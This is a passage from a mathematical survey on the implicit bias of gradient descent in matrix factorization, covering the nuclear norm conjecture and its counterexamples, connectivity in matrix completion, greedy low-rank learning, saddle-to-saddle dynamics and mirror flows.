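The inequality holds because no eigenvalue of $M$ exceeds 1, and the middle equalities hold because $Z$ and $W$ give the same measurements.

Gradient flow produces such an $M$ in the limit. Start from $W(0) = \varepsilon I$. Commuting symmetric matrices share a set of eigenvectors, so $W$ and $S$ do too, and each eigenvalue of the final $W$ is $\sigma_k = \varepsilon e^{2\lambda_k(S)}$. Now let $M = 2S/\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Taking logarithms gives

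$$\lambda_k(M) = 1 + \frac{\log \sigma_k}{\log(1/\varepsilon)} .$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the denominator goes to infinity. If $\sigma_k$ tends to a positive number, the fraction vanishes and $\lambda_k(M)$ tends to 1. If $\sigma_k$ tends to zero, its logarithm is negative and $\lambda_k(M)$ is below 1. Both conditions therefore hold in the limit.

The single measurement $4W_{11} + W_{22} = 4$ from the previous section illustrates this. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the flow ended near $\sigma_1 = 1$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.00003$. The formula gives $\lambda_1(M) = 1$ and $\lambda_2(M) = 0.25$, so $M$ is one quarter of the measurement matrix $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$. The endpoint has trace close to 1, while the fit with $W_{11} = 0$ has trace 4.

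When all the measurement matrices are diagonal, the model is a vector with entries $x_i = u_i^2$. The theorem then implies that gradient flow on $u$, from an initialization approaching zero, converges to the non-negative solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm, a preference that favors sparse solutions. Without the squaring, gradient flow would favor the smallest ℓ2 norm.

The proof depends only on the path staying on the curved surface, not on the particular errors $r_i(t)$. The conclusion therefore also holds if training uses a different subset of the measurements at each moment, as stochastic gradient descent does. But the proof requires infinitely small steps. A finite step moves along a straight line and leaves the surface, and so does a step with momentum, which adds a fraction of earlier steps to the current one. In ordinary least squares the surface is flat, so finite steps stay on it,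 with or without momentum.

### What happens when measurements do not commute

Requiring the measurement matrices to commute is a severe restriction. In matrix completion, the matrices for two observed entries commute only if the entries share neither a row nor a column. The theorem therefore covers completion only when each row and column contains at most one observed entry, which is too little data to recover the hidden entries. The theorem does not cover the $3\times 3$ grid, the MovieLens data or the random measurements in the planted problems.

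When the measurement matrices don't commute, the path of $W$ depends on the order of the errors as well as their totals. The solution is a product of many small exponentials, one for each moment, that can't be combined into the exponential of a sum. Pushing $W$ along $A_1$, then $A_2$, then back along each leaves a small displacement in a new direction, the commutator $A_1A_2 - A_2A_1$. Gunasekar and colleagues note that even two measurement matrices generally produce enough new directions to reach any positive semidefinite matrix, if the errors fluctuate wildly enough.

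Gunasekar et al. expected the errors in real training to be too smooth to move $W$ far in this way. A loop of steps of size $\delta$ moves $W$ by only about $\delta^2$ in the new direction, so a noticeable displacement takes about $1/\delta^2$ loops. They predicted that the extra terms would become negligible as the starting scale shrank, and their simulations supported this. A general proof still needed this step, which later turned out to be false.

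### The same theorem at every depth

Arora and colleagues found a problem with the theorem in 2019. They extended the commuting proof to products of any number $N \geq 3$ of factors, each starting at the same multiple of the identity, and again got the minimum nuclear norm. The growth law $d\sigma/dt = N\sigma^{2-2/N}g$ shows why. Integrating it from a start at $W(0) = \varepsilon I$, and scaling $S$ by a suitable constant to get $M$, gives

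$$\lambda_k(M) = 1 - \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma_k}\right)^{1-2/N} .$$

This again tends to 1 for every eigenvalue that stays positive, and it never exceeds 1.

It would have been natural to expect deeper products to minimize something closer to rank. The standard candidates are the Schatten quasi-norms, built from $\sum_k \sigma_k^p$ with $0 < p < 1$, a sum that approaches the rank as $p$ goes to zero. Arora and colleagues ruled these out with examples in every dimension from three up, and a $2\times2$ matrix already shows the idea. Suppose the data reveal only the diagonal, and both entries are 1. The measurements commute, and the flow from $\varepsilon I$ stays diagonal and ends at the identity matrix at every depth. But every matrix

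$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & e\\ e & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad -1 \leq e \leq 1,$$

also fits and has nuclear norm 2. With $p = \tfrac12$ the sum falls from 2 at $e = 0$ to 1.41 at $e = 1$, where the matrix has rank one. The flow ends at the worst of these fits by that measure, and its rank is twice the minimum.

In practice, depth changed the kind of solution that training favoured, although the theorem suggests it should not. Arora and colleagues completed random $100\times100$ matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, using full-size factors and starting weights with standard deviation $10^{-3}$. When they revealed few entries, products of three and four factors gave much more accurate predictions than products of two.

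They then compared each solution with the minimum nuclear norm fit. With plenty of observed entries, that fit was the true matrix, and factorizations of every depth converged to it. No experiment in this setting can distinguish a preference for low norm from a preference for low rank, because both lead to the same matrix. With fewer entries, the factorizations reached solutions with a higher nuclear norm than the minimum but a lower effective rank, a continuous substitute for rank. The difference was larger for three factors than for two.

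Too large an initialization could explain a gap in one run, but then the gap should close as the initialization shrinks. When Arora and colleagues divided the initialization scale of the two-factor model by 2 and by 4, its tendency toward low rank became stronger. Smaller initializations made no visible difference to the deeper models. They suggested that the same tendency caused the gaps in the 2017 experiments, and that plotting a measure of rank next to the nuclear norm would have revealed it. Their evidence was numerical, however, and experiments with nonzero initialization cannot refute a conjecture about the limit as initialization goes to zero.

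### A counterexample to the conjecture

Li and colleagues supplied the refutation with a symmetric $4\times4$ matrix, one size larger than the matrices in the 2017 grid. The data reveal only $W_{13} = 1$, $W_{14} = W_{23} = R$ and their mirror images, where $R$ is a number greater than 1. All the information is in the top-right block,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & R\\ R & ?\end{pmatrix} .$$

The fit with the smallest nuclear norm fills the gap with 1. This $4\times 4$ matrix has rank two, nonzero eigenvalues $2R+2$ and $2R-2$, and nuclear norm $4R$. Filling the gap with $R^2$ makes the block rank one, and the whole matrix can then be $uu^\top$ with $u = (1, R, 1, R)$, which has nuclear norm $2R^2 + 2$. For $R = 100$ the norms are 400 and 20,002. No other rank-one fit has a smaller nuclear norm, because every rank-one fit is $uu^\top$ with $u = (a, Ra, 1/a, R/a)$, up to sign, and its trace, which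 equals its nuclear norm, is smallest at $a = 1$.

Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow ends at the rank-one matrix as the initialization shrinks to zero. The proof holds for every full-rank $W_{\text{init}}$, so the conjecture fails for all of these starting directions. As described in the previous section, $W$ is almost exactly rank one when the early phase ends. The proof adds a theorem about what follows. If the path from there leads to a rank-one matrix that fits the data, the flow stops at that matrix because no error remains. The argument does not use the nuclear norm.

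The outcome in this example depends strongly on the scale of the initialization. The two largest eigenvalues of the matrix of observed entries are $\tfrac12(\sqrt{1+4R^2} + 1)$ and $\tfrac12(\sqrt{1+4R^2} - 1)$, which for $R = 100$ are about 100.5 and 99.5. The two directions therefore grow at almost the same rate. Starting from $W(0) = \varepsilon I$, the second is still about $\varepsilon^{0.01}$ times the size of the first when the first reaches the scale of the data. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ that factor is 0.87, so both directions are large and the flow ends near the rank-two matrix with norm 400. Even $\varepsilon = 10^{-100}$ would leave the second direction at about a tenth of the first. The example thus refutes the conjecture in the limit $\varepsilon \to 0$, but at any practical starting scale a run from the identity would appear to confirm it. The failure is easier to observe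 with a smaller $R$. For $R = 3$ the rank-two solution has norm 12 and the rank-one solution has norm 20, and from $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ the second direction reaches only about 2% of the first.

### A case in which every norm grows without bound

One could still hope that some other norm describes the endpoint. Arora and colleagues had conjectured that none does, and Razin and Cohen proved it with a $2\times2$ matrix in which the data fix three entries:

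$$\begin{pmatrix} ? & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix} .$$

This is a limiting case of the previous example. Dividing that block by $R$ gives entries $1/R$, 1 and 1. As $R$ grows, $1/R$ goes to zero and the value that would make the block rank one goes to infinity.

Every fit has determinant −1 and therefore rank 2. If $x$ is the hidden entry, the nuclear, Frobenius and spectral norms are all smallest at $x = 0$. As $|x|$ grows, the larger singular value goes to infinity and the smaller goes to zero, because their product is always 1. The matrix therefore gets arbitrarily close to rank one. Low norm requires a small $|x|$ and closeness to rank one requires a large $|x|$, so no fit achieves both.

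The outcome depends on the sign of the initial determinant. Under the growth law for balanced starts with two or more factors, a singular value can approach zero but never cross it, so the determinant keeps its sign throughout training. If it starts positive, then $W_{11}W_{22} > W_{12}W_{21}$ always holds. As the loss approaches 0, the right side approaches 1 and $W_{22}$ approaches 0, so $|W_{11}|$ must grow without limit. When the loss (half the sum of the squared errors) reaches 0.00005, no observed entry is off by more than 0.01, so the hidden entry must exceed 98 in absolute value.

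All norms on $2 \times 2$ matrices are equivalent up to constants, so every norm goes to infinity as $|W_{11}|$ does. Razin and Cohen show that quasi-norms do too. Meanwhile, the effective rank falls towards 1. They compute it by normalizing the singular values to sum to 1 and taking the exponential of their entropy, so it equals 2 when the two singular values are equal and is close to 1 when one is much larger than the other.

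A random initialization has a positive determinant with probability one half, because flipping the sign of one row flips the sign of the determinant and leaves a symmetric distribution unchanged. Scaling the initialization down doesn't change the determinant's sign, so it doesn't avoid the problem. When the determinant is negative, the theorem gives no bound, and gradient flow can converge to the solution with the smallest norm. For example, if it starts at a small multiple of the matrix whose unobserved entry is 0, it moves in a straight line to that matrix.

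Norms go to infinity if the loss goes to zero, but Razin and Cohen prove that the loss goes to zero only with two factors and an initialization at a positive multiple of the identity. In their experiments, the loss also fell and the hidden entry grew at other depths. Runs with initializations that were not exactly balanced followed the same curve at first, then left it, and the hidden entry grew less from then on. Balance, smaller steps, smaller initializations and greater depth all strengthened the effect, and the largest change came between two and three factors.

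One can also object on technical grounds that the 2017 conjecture applies only when the limit $\hat W$ exists, and here it doesn't, since the hidden entry goes to infinity. Razin and Cohen answer this by replacing the observed 0 with a small number. If $W_{22} = 0.1$ and the determinant starts positive, the hidden entry must end at 10 or more, which gives a nuclear norm of at least 10.1. The smallest nuclear norm among the fits is 2, reached when the hidden entry is 0.1. Moving the observed entry closer to zero can make the ratio of the final norm to the smallest possible norm as large as one likes, for any chosen norm, while every quantity stays finite.

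Growing weights and falling rank also occur together outside this example. In *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025) observe that many theories assume the weights stay bounded, yet the bias towards low rank persists in runs where they grow without limit. As the factors grow, they line up with a few directions. Hou and colleagues separate the two effects with a model of the form $UDV^\top$, in which $U$ and $V$ cannot exceed a fixed norm and a diagonal matrix $D$ carries the scale. In their experiments, this model produced solutions of exactly low rank, whereas ordinary factorizations give only approximately low rank.

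### How the observed entries connect

By this point, proofs and experiments supported both norm minimization and rank minimization. For matrix completion, Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, explain much of the disagreement by the positions of the observed entries. These entries define a graph in which each row and each column is a point, and a line joins a row to a column when the entry where they meet is observed. The data are connected if a path links any two points, ignoring rows and columns without observations. Bai and colleagues assume that all observed values are nonzero.

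They trained two-factor models from very small random initial values on every pattern of observed entries in a $3\times 3$ matrix. The model found a fit of the lowest possible rank exactly when the data were connected. They saw the same on $4\times4$ matrices with true ranks from 1 to 3. They also tested 100 random $10\times10$ matrices of rank one, revealing only 19 entries of each, the number of degrees of freedom of such a matrix. The model recovered the matrices accurately from two connected patterns and poorly from a disconnected one.

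Three of their matrices, each with one more observation than the last, show the change:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & ?\\ 3 & ? & ?\\ ? & ? & 5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & ?\\ 3 & 4 & ?\\ ? & ? & 5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & ?\\ 3 & 4 & ?\\ 6 & ? & 5\end{pmatrix} .$$

For the matrix on the left, the model's fit had neither the lowest rank nor the smallest nuclear norm. In the middle, it had the smallest nuclear norm but not the lowest rank. On the right, where the added 6 connects the data, it had rank two, the lowest possible, but not the smallest nuclear norm.

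This follows from the flow equations, in which the error at an observed entry changes only the row of $U$ and the row of $V$ that produce that entry. If the observed entries fall into groups that share no rows or columns, the groups train independently. In the left matrix, the top-left $2\times2$ block therefore trains separately from the lone 5, and its lowest-rank completion has a 6 in the gap, since $2\times3/1 = 6$. A rank-one fit of the whole matrix exists, but it would require the two groups to line up along the same hidden direction. Training does not push them to do so, and the angle between them depends on the random start. The model therefore ends with rank 2 instead of 1. Its nuclear norm is at least 12.07, because the block with a 6 contributes 7.07 and the entry 5 contributes 5, while a fit with 1 in the block's gap and zeros between the groups has nuclear norm 10.

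When every group is a completely observed block, as in the middle matrix, only the entries between groups are free. Bai and colleagues prove that if the limit then exists and fits the data, it has minimum nuclear norm for any full-rank start. This result covers cases that the 2017 theorem does not, since entries in the same block share rows and columns and their measurement matrices don't commute. The smallest example of this block structure is the matrix with two observed ones on its diagonal. Its two entries are separate groups, and every angle between them gives the same nuclear norm, which explains why the rank can end above the minimum.

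The counterexamples of Li and colleagues and of Razin and Cohen have the opposite structure. Each has three observed entries in a $2\times2$ block, so both rows and both columns are connected. Only one value of the hidden entry gives rank one (or none, if the opposite corner is 0), and it can be far from the value that minimizes the norm.

Connectivity is also necessary for recovery. If the data are disconnected, one can multiply the rows of $U$ in one group by 2 and divide the matching rows of $V$ by 2. The observed entries and the rank don't change, but the entries between the groups do, so no method could recover those entries from the low-rank assumption alone. A low-rank completion is therefore worth looking for only when the data are connected, and in that setting the model tends to find it.

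Bai and colleagues prove the nuclear norm result, but their theorem on minimum rank assumes that the path reaches the best available fit at each rank before moving to the next. They do not prove that connected data guarantee this, and their support for it comes from experiments on matrices no larger than $10 \times 10$. They also note that some cases may need extremely small initial values, which slow training.

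### Where the nuclear norm still applies

The conjecture has been proved for commuting measurements with identity initialization, at any depth, and for matrix completion problems made of separate, fully observed blocks. It also holds when there are enough suitable measurements that the lowest-rank fit and the minimum nuclear norm fit are the same matrix, a case that recovery guarantees cover.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) describes follow-up work by Gunasekar and others on factorized models trained with an exponential loss, which is common in classification. This loss keeps decreasing as the outputs grow, so the weights never converge. The direction of the factorized solution is tied to the maximum-margin solution of unit nuclear norm, the one that separates the classes by the widest gap for its size. The result assumes that the directions of the updates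 and gradients converge, but it does not require infinitesimal steps or the small initialization that matters so much under squared error.

The minimum-nuclear-norm solution is also often a reasonable approximation to the one gradient descent finds. The MovieLens run ended within 6% of the minimum nuclear norm, and in the example of Li and colleagues with $R = 100$, gradient flow from any practical multiple of the identity ends near the minimum-norm matrix. But when data are scarce, smaller initializations and deeper factorizations move the solution away from the minimum norm and towards lower rank, and in MovieLens the solution with the higher norm predicted better.

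Nobody has found a function to replace the nuclear norm whose minimum gives the endpoint in general. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) treats matrix factorization as a heuristic for minimizing rank and notes that no explicit expression for the bias is known. *Compressive Sensing* (August 2026), an introduction to the field, still presents the low-rank bias in underdetermined recovery as an expectation, and supports it with experiments on $20\times20$ matrices of rank 2 at depths of two to four. Rank also doesn't fully determine the endpoint, since many matrices can share the lowest rank, as in the connected $3\times3$ example above. Predicting which of them the flow reaches requires following its path.

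## Learning one rank at a time

The solution a factorized model reaches depends on its training path. For two factors, Li and colleagues describe that path with the greedy low-rank learning algorithm, which raises the rank by one whenever it cannot make further progress at the current rank. They argue that gradient flow on a full-size factor, started near zero, passes through the same matrices in the same order. Their counterexample to the nuclear norm conjecture came from this theory.

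### The greedy algorithm

As before, the model is $W = UU^\top$ and training reduces $\tfrac12 f(UU^\top)$ for a convex $f$. The algorithm starts with no columns in $U$, so $W = 0$, and adds one column per phase.

1. Compute the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ of $-\nabla f(W)$ and a unit eigenvector $v$ for it. If $\lambda_1 \leq 0$, return $W$.
2. Otherwise append the column $\sqrt{\delta}\,v$ to $U$, where $\delta$ is very small.
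3. Run gradient descent on all the columns of $U$ until the gradient vanishes, then go back to step 1.

The new column adds $\delta vv^\top$ to $W$ and lowers the loss by $\tfrac12\delta\lambda_1$ to first order. No other column of the same length lowers it more.

The stopping rule works because $f$ is convex. When step 3 ends, $\nabla f(W)\,U = 0$, and so $\langle \nabla f(W), W\rangle = 0$. If $\nabla f(W)$ has no negative eigenvalue, then every positive semidefinite $Z$ satisfies

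$$f(Z) \;\geq\; f(W) + \langle \nabla f(W), Z - W\rangle \;=\; f(W) + \langle \nabla f(W), Z\rangle \;\geq\; f(W).$$

The returned matrix therefore fits the data as well as any positive semidefinite matrix can.

For a fully observed target with eigenvalues 4 and 1, written in its eigenvector basis, the algorithm starts with $-\nabla f(0) = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, adds a column along the first axis and descends to $\mathrm{diag}(4, 0)$. There $-\nabla f = \mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$, so it adds a column along the second axis and ends at the target.

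Rank-one matrix pursuit, an earlier greedy method for matrix completion, chooses new directions in the same way. It then keeps each direction fixed and adjusts only the weights, whereas greedy low-rank learning retrains all of $U$ in every phase, so earlier directions can change when a new one is added. On synthetic completion problems, Li and colleagues found that their algorithm fully recovered the true matrix, while rank-one matrix pursuit, nuclear norm minimization and gradient descent from a moderately small start all had difficulty.

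### Why gradient flow takes the same path

A full-size $U$ has all its columns from the start, each almost zero, so gradient flow never adds one. The saddle at the origin determines which direction grows.

While $W$ is small, its component along $v_iv_j^\top$ grows at rate $\mu_i + \mu_j$, where the $\mu_i$ and $v_i$ are again the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $-\nabla f(0)$. The fastest rate is $2\mu_1$ and the next is $\mu_1 + \mu_2$. If $\mu_1 > \mu_2$, two different tiny starts both turn into multiples of $v_1v_1^\top$ before they are large enough for the loss to look nonlinear. They then differ only in size, and a difference in size amounts to a delay. The run that starts smaller follows the same path later, with a delay of

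$$\frac{1}{2\mu_1}\log\frac{1}{v_1^\top W(0)\,v_1}.$$

A positive semidefinite $W(0)$ cannot have a negative component along $v_1v_1^\top$, so there is only one such path rather than two opposite ones. The greedy algorithm starts on this path because its first column is $\sqrt\delta\,v_1$.

The proof has to balance two demands. The linear phase must last long enough for $v_1$ to dominate, and it must end before $W$ is so large that the linear approximation fails. A smaller start leaves more room between the two. Li and colleagues show that at any fixed point in time, after correcting for the delay, the distance between the flow and the greedy path is at most a constant times

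$$\|W(0)\|_F^{\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)/(3\mu_1-\mu_2)}.$$

When the two leading eigenvalues are close, this exponent is tiny and the guarantee improves very slowly as the start shrinks.

The same argument applies if the flow comes close to the rank-one matrix $\overline W_1$ at which the first phase ends, and $\overline W_1$ does not fit the data. The components in the other directions are still nearly zero. Near $\overline W_1$ they grow at rates set by the eigenvalues of $-\nabla f(\overline W_1)$, and the component along the top eigenvector should again grow fastest. The flow then leaves $\overline W_1$ along the direction in which the greedy algorithm would add its second column.

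### Proof for the first phase, assumptions for the rest

Li and colleagues prove the first phase under one main condition, that $\mu_1 > \mu_2$ and $\mu_1 > 0$. If $f$ is also analytic, and the rank-one path stays bounded and ends at a matrix that fits the data, they prove that the flow's endpoint approaches that matrix as the initialization shrinks to zero.

If the rank-one endpoint does not fit, the theorem covers only the time up to the neighbourhood of $\overline W_1$. However small the start, the flow eventually leaves this neighbourhood, because it has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle. Its later path depends on how it arrived. The theorem for later phases assumes that the saddle is a local minimizer among matrices of its rank, that the top eigenvalue of $-\nabla f$ there is unique, and that the flow approaches in a suitable direction. The last condition requires the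 component along the new eigenvector to remain a fixed share of the distance to the saddle as the start shrinks. Li and colleagues expect these conditions to hold in typical problems but do not prove it.

They can fail, for example when we observe only $W_{11} = 2$ and $W_{22} = 1$. The first phase leads to $\mathrm{diag}(2, 0)$, and the greedy algorithm then reaches $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$. Under gradient flow the two rows of $U$ only change length, so $W_{12} = \cos\theta\,\sqrt{W_{11}W_{22}}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the rows at the start. Near $\mathrm{diag}(2, 0)$ the entry $W_{22}$ is tiny and $W_{12}$, which scales with its square root, is much larger, so the share of the distance from $\mathrm{diag}(2, 0)$ that lies along the new eigenvector goes to zero. The flow ends with $W_{12} = \sqrt2\cos\theta$, which depends on the random start however small it is. These data are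 disconnected in the sense of Bai and colleagues, because the two observed entries share no row or column.

Li and colleagues compared the whole path of gradient descent with that of the greedy algorithm on a random $20\times20$ positive semidefinite matrix of rank 3, with eigenvalues 17.41, 8.85 and 4.31. They revealed each entry and its mirror image together with probability 0.3, or about 63 of the 210 distinct entries. A symmetric matrix of this size and rank has 57 degrees of freedom. The greedy algorithm recovered the matrix in three phases. They then ran gradient descent from random full-rank starting points of several magnitudes, with 20 seeds for each, and measured the distance from each matrix on its path to the nearest point on the greedy path. This distance shrank towards zero in all three phases as the starting magnitude decreased.

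This is good evidence that the later phases work as described on random low-rank problems. The limit is approached slowly in this problem because the two largest eigenvalues of $-\nabla f(0)$ were close, at 6.23 and 5.41. The exponent in the bound is therefore about 0.06, so a start ten times smaller improves the guarantee by only about 13%.

The greedy algorithm doesn't have this problem, since it starts each phase exactly along the leading eigenvector. Li and colleagues also ran gradient descent from starts of size $10^{-1}$ down to $10^{-5}$, once from $v_1v_1^\top$ and once from a random full-rank matrix. The rank-one starts came orders of magnitude closer to a reference run that started at $10^{-48}$, so the algorithm also approximates an infinitesimal start with less computation.

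### Ending above the minimum rank

An algorithm that raises the rank only when it must does not always find the lowest-rank fit. Li and colleagues expected that it would generally find a rank-one fit when one exists, because gradient methods rarely get stuck at saddle points. But a narrow factor can also have local minima that are not global, and if a phase ends in one, the algorithm can move on to a higher rank even though a fit exists at the current rank.

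A small sensing problem shows this. Let $W$ be a $3\times3$ positive semidefinite matrix with zeros off the diagonal, which the data reveal, and two further measurements:

$$4W_{11} + W_{33} = 1, \qquad 3W_{22} + W_{33} = 1.$$

The fits are the matrices $\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\tfrac{1-z}{4}, \tfrac{1-z}{3}, z\right)$ with $0 \leq z \leq 1$. Only $\mathrm{diag}(0, 0, 1)$ has rank one, and the greedy algorithm does not reach it.

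| Stop | $W$ | $-\nabla f(W)$ | Loss $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $\mathrm{diag}(0, 0, 0)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(4, 3, 2)$ | 1 |
| After phase 1 | $\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac14, 0, 0)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(0, 3, 1)$ | ½ |
| After phase 2 | $\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac14, \tfrac13, 0)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(0, 0, 0)$ | 0 |

The algorithm returns a matrix of rank two. The third axis would satisfy both measurements, but each measurement gives it a weight of only 1, so it has the smallest initial slope of the three, and the algorithm uses only that slope. If the loss weights the off-diagonal errors more than 24 times as heavily as the other two, $\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac14, 0, 0)$ is a local minimum among rank-one matrices, and a slightly different first column leads to the same minimum.

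Gradient flow from $W(0) = \varepsilon I$ agrees with the algorithm. It ends with $W_{33} \approx 0.49\,\varepsilon^{5/12}$, which is about 0.0015 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, and the other two values close to $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac13$. Its nuclear norm there is $\tfrac{7}{12}$, the smallest of any fit, while the rank-one matrix has nuclear norm 1. In the $4\times4$ counterexample of Li and colleagues, the flow instead reached the solution with lower rank and higher nuclear norm. The greedy path predicts the endpoint in both cases, whereas neither rank nor nuclear norm does.

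### The time spent near saddles

The flow spends longer near each stop when the initialization is smaller. With two factors, a direction that has size $s$ when the flow arrives at a stop grows at rate $2\mu$, where $\mu$ is its eigenvalue there, so it takes about $\frac{1}{2\mu}\log\frac1s$ to reach order one. In the $3\times3$ example, the flow stays near zero for $\frac18\log\frac1\varepsilon$ but near the rank-one stop for only $\frac1{24}\log\frac1\varepsilon$, because the next direction had already been growing while the flow was near zero. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, these times are 1.7 and 0.6.

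With $N \geq 3$ factors the wait near zero grows, as before, as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Chou and colleagues find the same power for ordinary gradient descent on a fully observed target. The number of steps before an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ starts to rise scales as $1/(\lambda_i\,\varepsilon^{1-2/N})$, so reducing $\varepsilon$ lengthens the intervals between successive rises by the same factor as the first wait. Cutting $\varepsilon$ by a factor of a thousand adds about $3.5/\lambda_i$ to the wait with two factors, but multiplies it by 10 with three factors and by 32 with four. In the $20\times20$ test, Li and colleagues used adaptive step sizes, which grow when the gradient is small, to make the runs with three and four factors converge faster.

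In exchange, deeper models can start from larger weights, because the unwanted directions stay closer to their starting size during the first phase. With two factors, the second direction in the $20\times20$ test grows to about $\varepsilon^{0.13}$ in that phase, or 0.16 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, and each later phase raises the size of the remaining unwanted directions to another power below one. With three or more factors, the unwanted directions stay of order $\varepsilon$ in the first phase, and Li and colleagues conjecture that later phases also multiply their size only by a constant. Their experiments with three and four factors support the conjecture: gradient descent came much closer to the greedy stops than with two factors, and it found low-rank solutions from starts of around $10^{-3}$.

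The greedy algorithm has a deep version, in which each phase widens every factor by one and sets the new entries to $\delta^{1/N}$, so that the product again gains $\delta vv^\top$. The first phase of gradient flow follows this algorithm, but the proved bound on the distance between them at a fixed time weakens with depth, scaling as $\varepsilon^{0.27}$ for three factors and $\varepsilon^{0.17}$ for four. The matrix still stays close to rank one, because all eigenvalues after the first stay of order $\varepsilon$. Nearly all of the permitted error is therefore a difference between two rank-one matrices.

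### Deep linear networks from random starts

Li and colleagues' theorem for deep factorizations requires the factors to start at a multiple of the identity. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, avoid this requirement by tracking the factors instead of their product. They draw all the weights from a Gaussian distribution, multiply them by $\alpha$ and let $\alpha$ go to zero, and they impose no balance condition.

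Rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer changes the weights but not their product, so every escape path belongs to a family of rotated copies. Jacot and colleagues prove that the path away from the origin is unique up to such rotations. It is the path of a network with one unit in each hidden layer, embedded in the wide network with all other weights at zero. Gradient flow keeps those weights at zero, so each factor has rank one along the path. The theorem requires the gradient at $W = 0$ to have a unique largest singular value, which is true for squared error on generic data.

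The result holds with probability 1 for two or three factors and with probability at least ½ for four or more. The bound for four or more is weaker because of a gap in the proof. With more than two factors, the saddle at the origin is not strict, so one has to show that the flow does not get stuck there or at a saddle connected to it. Jacot and colleagues showed this for three factors and conjecture that the probability is 1 at every depth.

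They too prove only the first step. They conjecture that the flow then visits saddles of increasing rank until it reaches a global minimum or its weights grow to infinity. They trained a network with four factors and hidden layers of width 100 to complete a $10\times10$ matrix of rank 3, and saw three plateaus in the loss, one for each saddle. As with Li and colleagues, the obstacle to a full proof is that the flow might approach the next saddle from a bad direction. For networks with nonlinear units, *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) also studies the first escape and finds a low-rank bias there.

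### Diagonal networks and mirror flows

Theorists can describe every step of the learning process for vectors. A two-layer diagonal linear network represents a vector $x$ as the entrywise product $u \circ v$ of two weight vectors. When the weights start small, the coordinates of $x$, rather than singular values, switch on one after another. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, set out to describe all the saddles the network visits and when it jumps between them. Their result assumes that the data are in general position, which excludes certain coincidences. Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows*, remove this assumption and place the result in a more general theory.

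In a mirror flow, the gradient moves a transformed copy of the parameters. The weight-tied case $x_i = u_i^2$ is an example. With the factor of ½ in the loss used above, $dx_i/dt = -2x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, so the gradient acts additively on the logarithm:

$$\frac{d\log x_i}{dt} = -2\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

If every coordinate starts at $\varepsilon$ and we divide both the logarithms and the time by $\log\frac1\varepsilon$, the rescaled logarithm $z_i$ begins at −1. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, $x_i = \varepsilon^{-z_i}$ vanishes while $z_i$ is negative, so $x_i$ can be positive only once $z_i$ has reached 0. For convex quadratic losses, Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien prove that in this limit, at almost every time, $x$ minimizes the loss over the non-negative vectors whose nonzero coordinates all have $z_i = 0$. The solution therefore stays constant between jumps.

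When the flow starts at $\varepsilon I$, the $3\times3$ example follows these rules exactly, because the matrix stays diagonal. The three values of $z$ first rise at rates 8, 6 and 4. The first reaches 0 at rescaled time $\frac18$, and $W_{11}$ jumps to $\frac14$. The other two are then at $-\frac14$ and $-\frac12$ and continue at rates 6 and 2. The second reaches 0 at time $\frac16$, and $W_{22}$ jumps to $\frac13$. The loss is now zero, so the third stays at $-\frac5{12}$, which gives the exponent $\frac5{12}$ in the final value of $W_{33}$. In this case the whole greedy path has a proof, including its end at rank two.

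When $u$ and $v$ are separate vectors, coordinates can take either sign. If every coordinate starts at $u = 2\varepsilon$ and $v = 0$, the limit is a flow governed by the ℓ1 norm, known in signal processing as the inverse scale space method. Signal processing researchers use it to recover sparse signals without the shrinkage that an explicit ℓ1 penalty causes.

Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien also apply their theorem to positive semidefinite matrices, with the matrix logarithm in place of the coordinatewise one. The rank again rises in steps, but the solution keeps moving between them because the allowed directions can rotate. This flow matches the factorized flow when all the matrices involved commute, as in the diagonal example. In general the two differ, because under the factorization $UU^\top$ the gradient does not act additively on $\log W$.

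Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien ran both flows on the same $10\times10$ problems, with 20 measurements and four random seeds, starting from $10^{-100}I$. Both flows learned one eigenvalue at a time, but they could stop at different intermediate matrices and activate eigenvalues in a different order. The factorized flow also stayed longer at each intermediate matrix and left it more abruptly. They conclude that one should be cautious about applying results from diagonal networks to matrix factorization. The diagonal model has a complete description, but for matrices with noncommuting measurements, the description of every step after the first still depends on assumptions about how the flow arrives.

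## Recovery guarantees and the restricted isometry assumption

If the measurements satisfy a suitable condition, gradient descent on a factorized model from a small initialization provably recovers the unknown low-rank matrix, and the proof doesn't need to assume how the flow arrives at each stationary point along the way. The condition is usually the restricted isometry property (RIP), which underpins most guarantees for recovery from linear measurements, according to *Preconditioned subgradient method for composite optimization* (2025).

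### What the property provides

Let $W^*$ be a $d\times d$ positive semidefinite matrix of rank $r$, and let $A_1,\dots,A_m$ be symmetric measurement matrices with results $y_i = \langle A_i, W^*\rangle$. The measurements satisfy $(r,\delta)$-RIP if every matrix $X$ of rank at most $r$ obeys

$$(1-\delta)\,\|X\|_F^2 \;\leq\; \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \langle A_i, X\rangle^2 \;\leq\; (1+\delta)\,\|X\|_F^2 .$$

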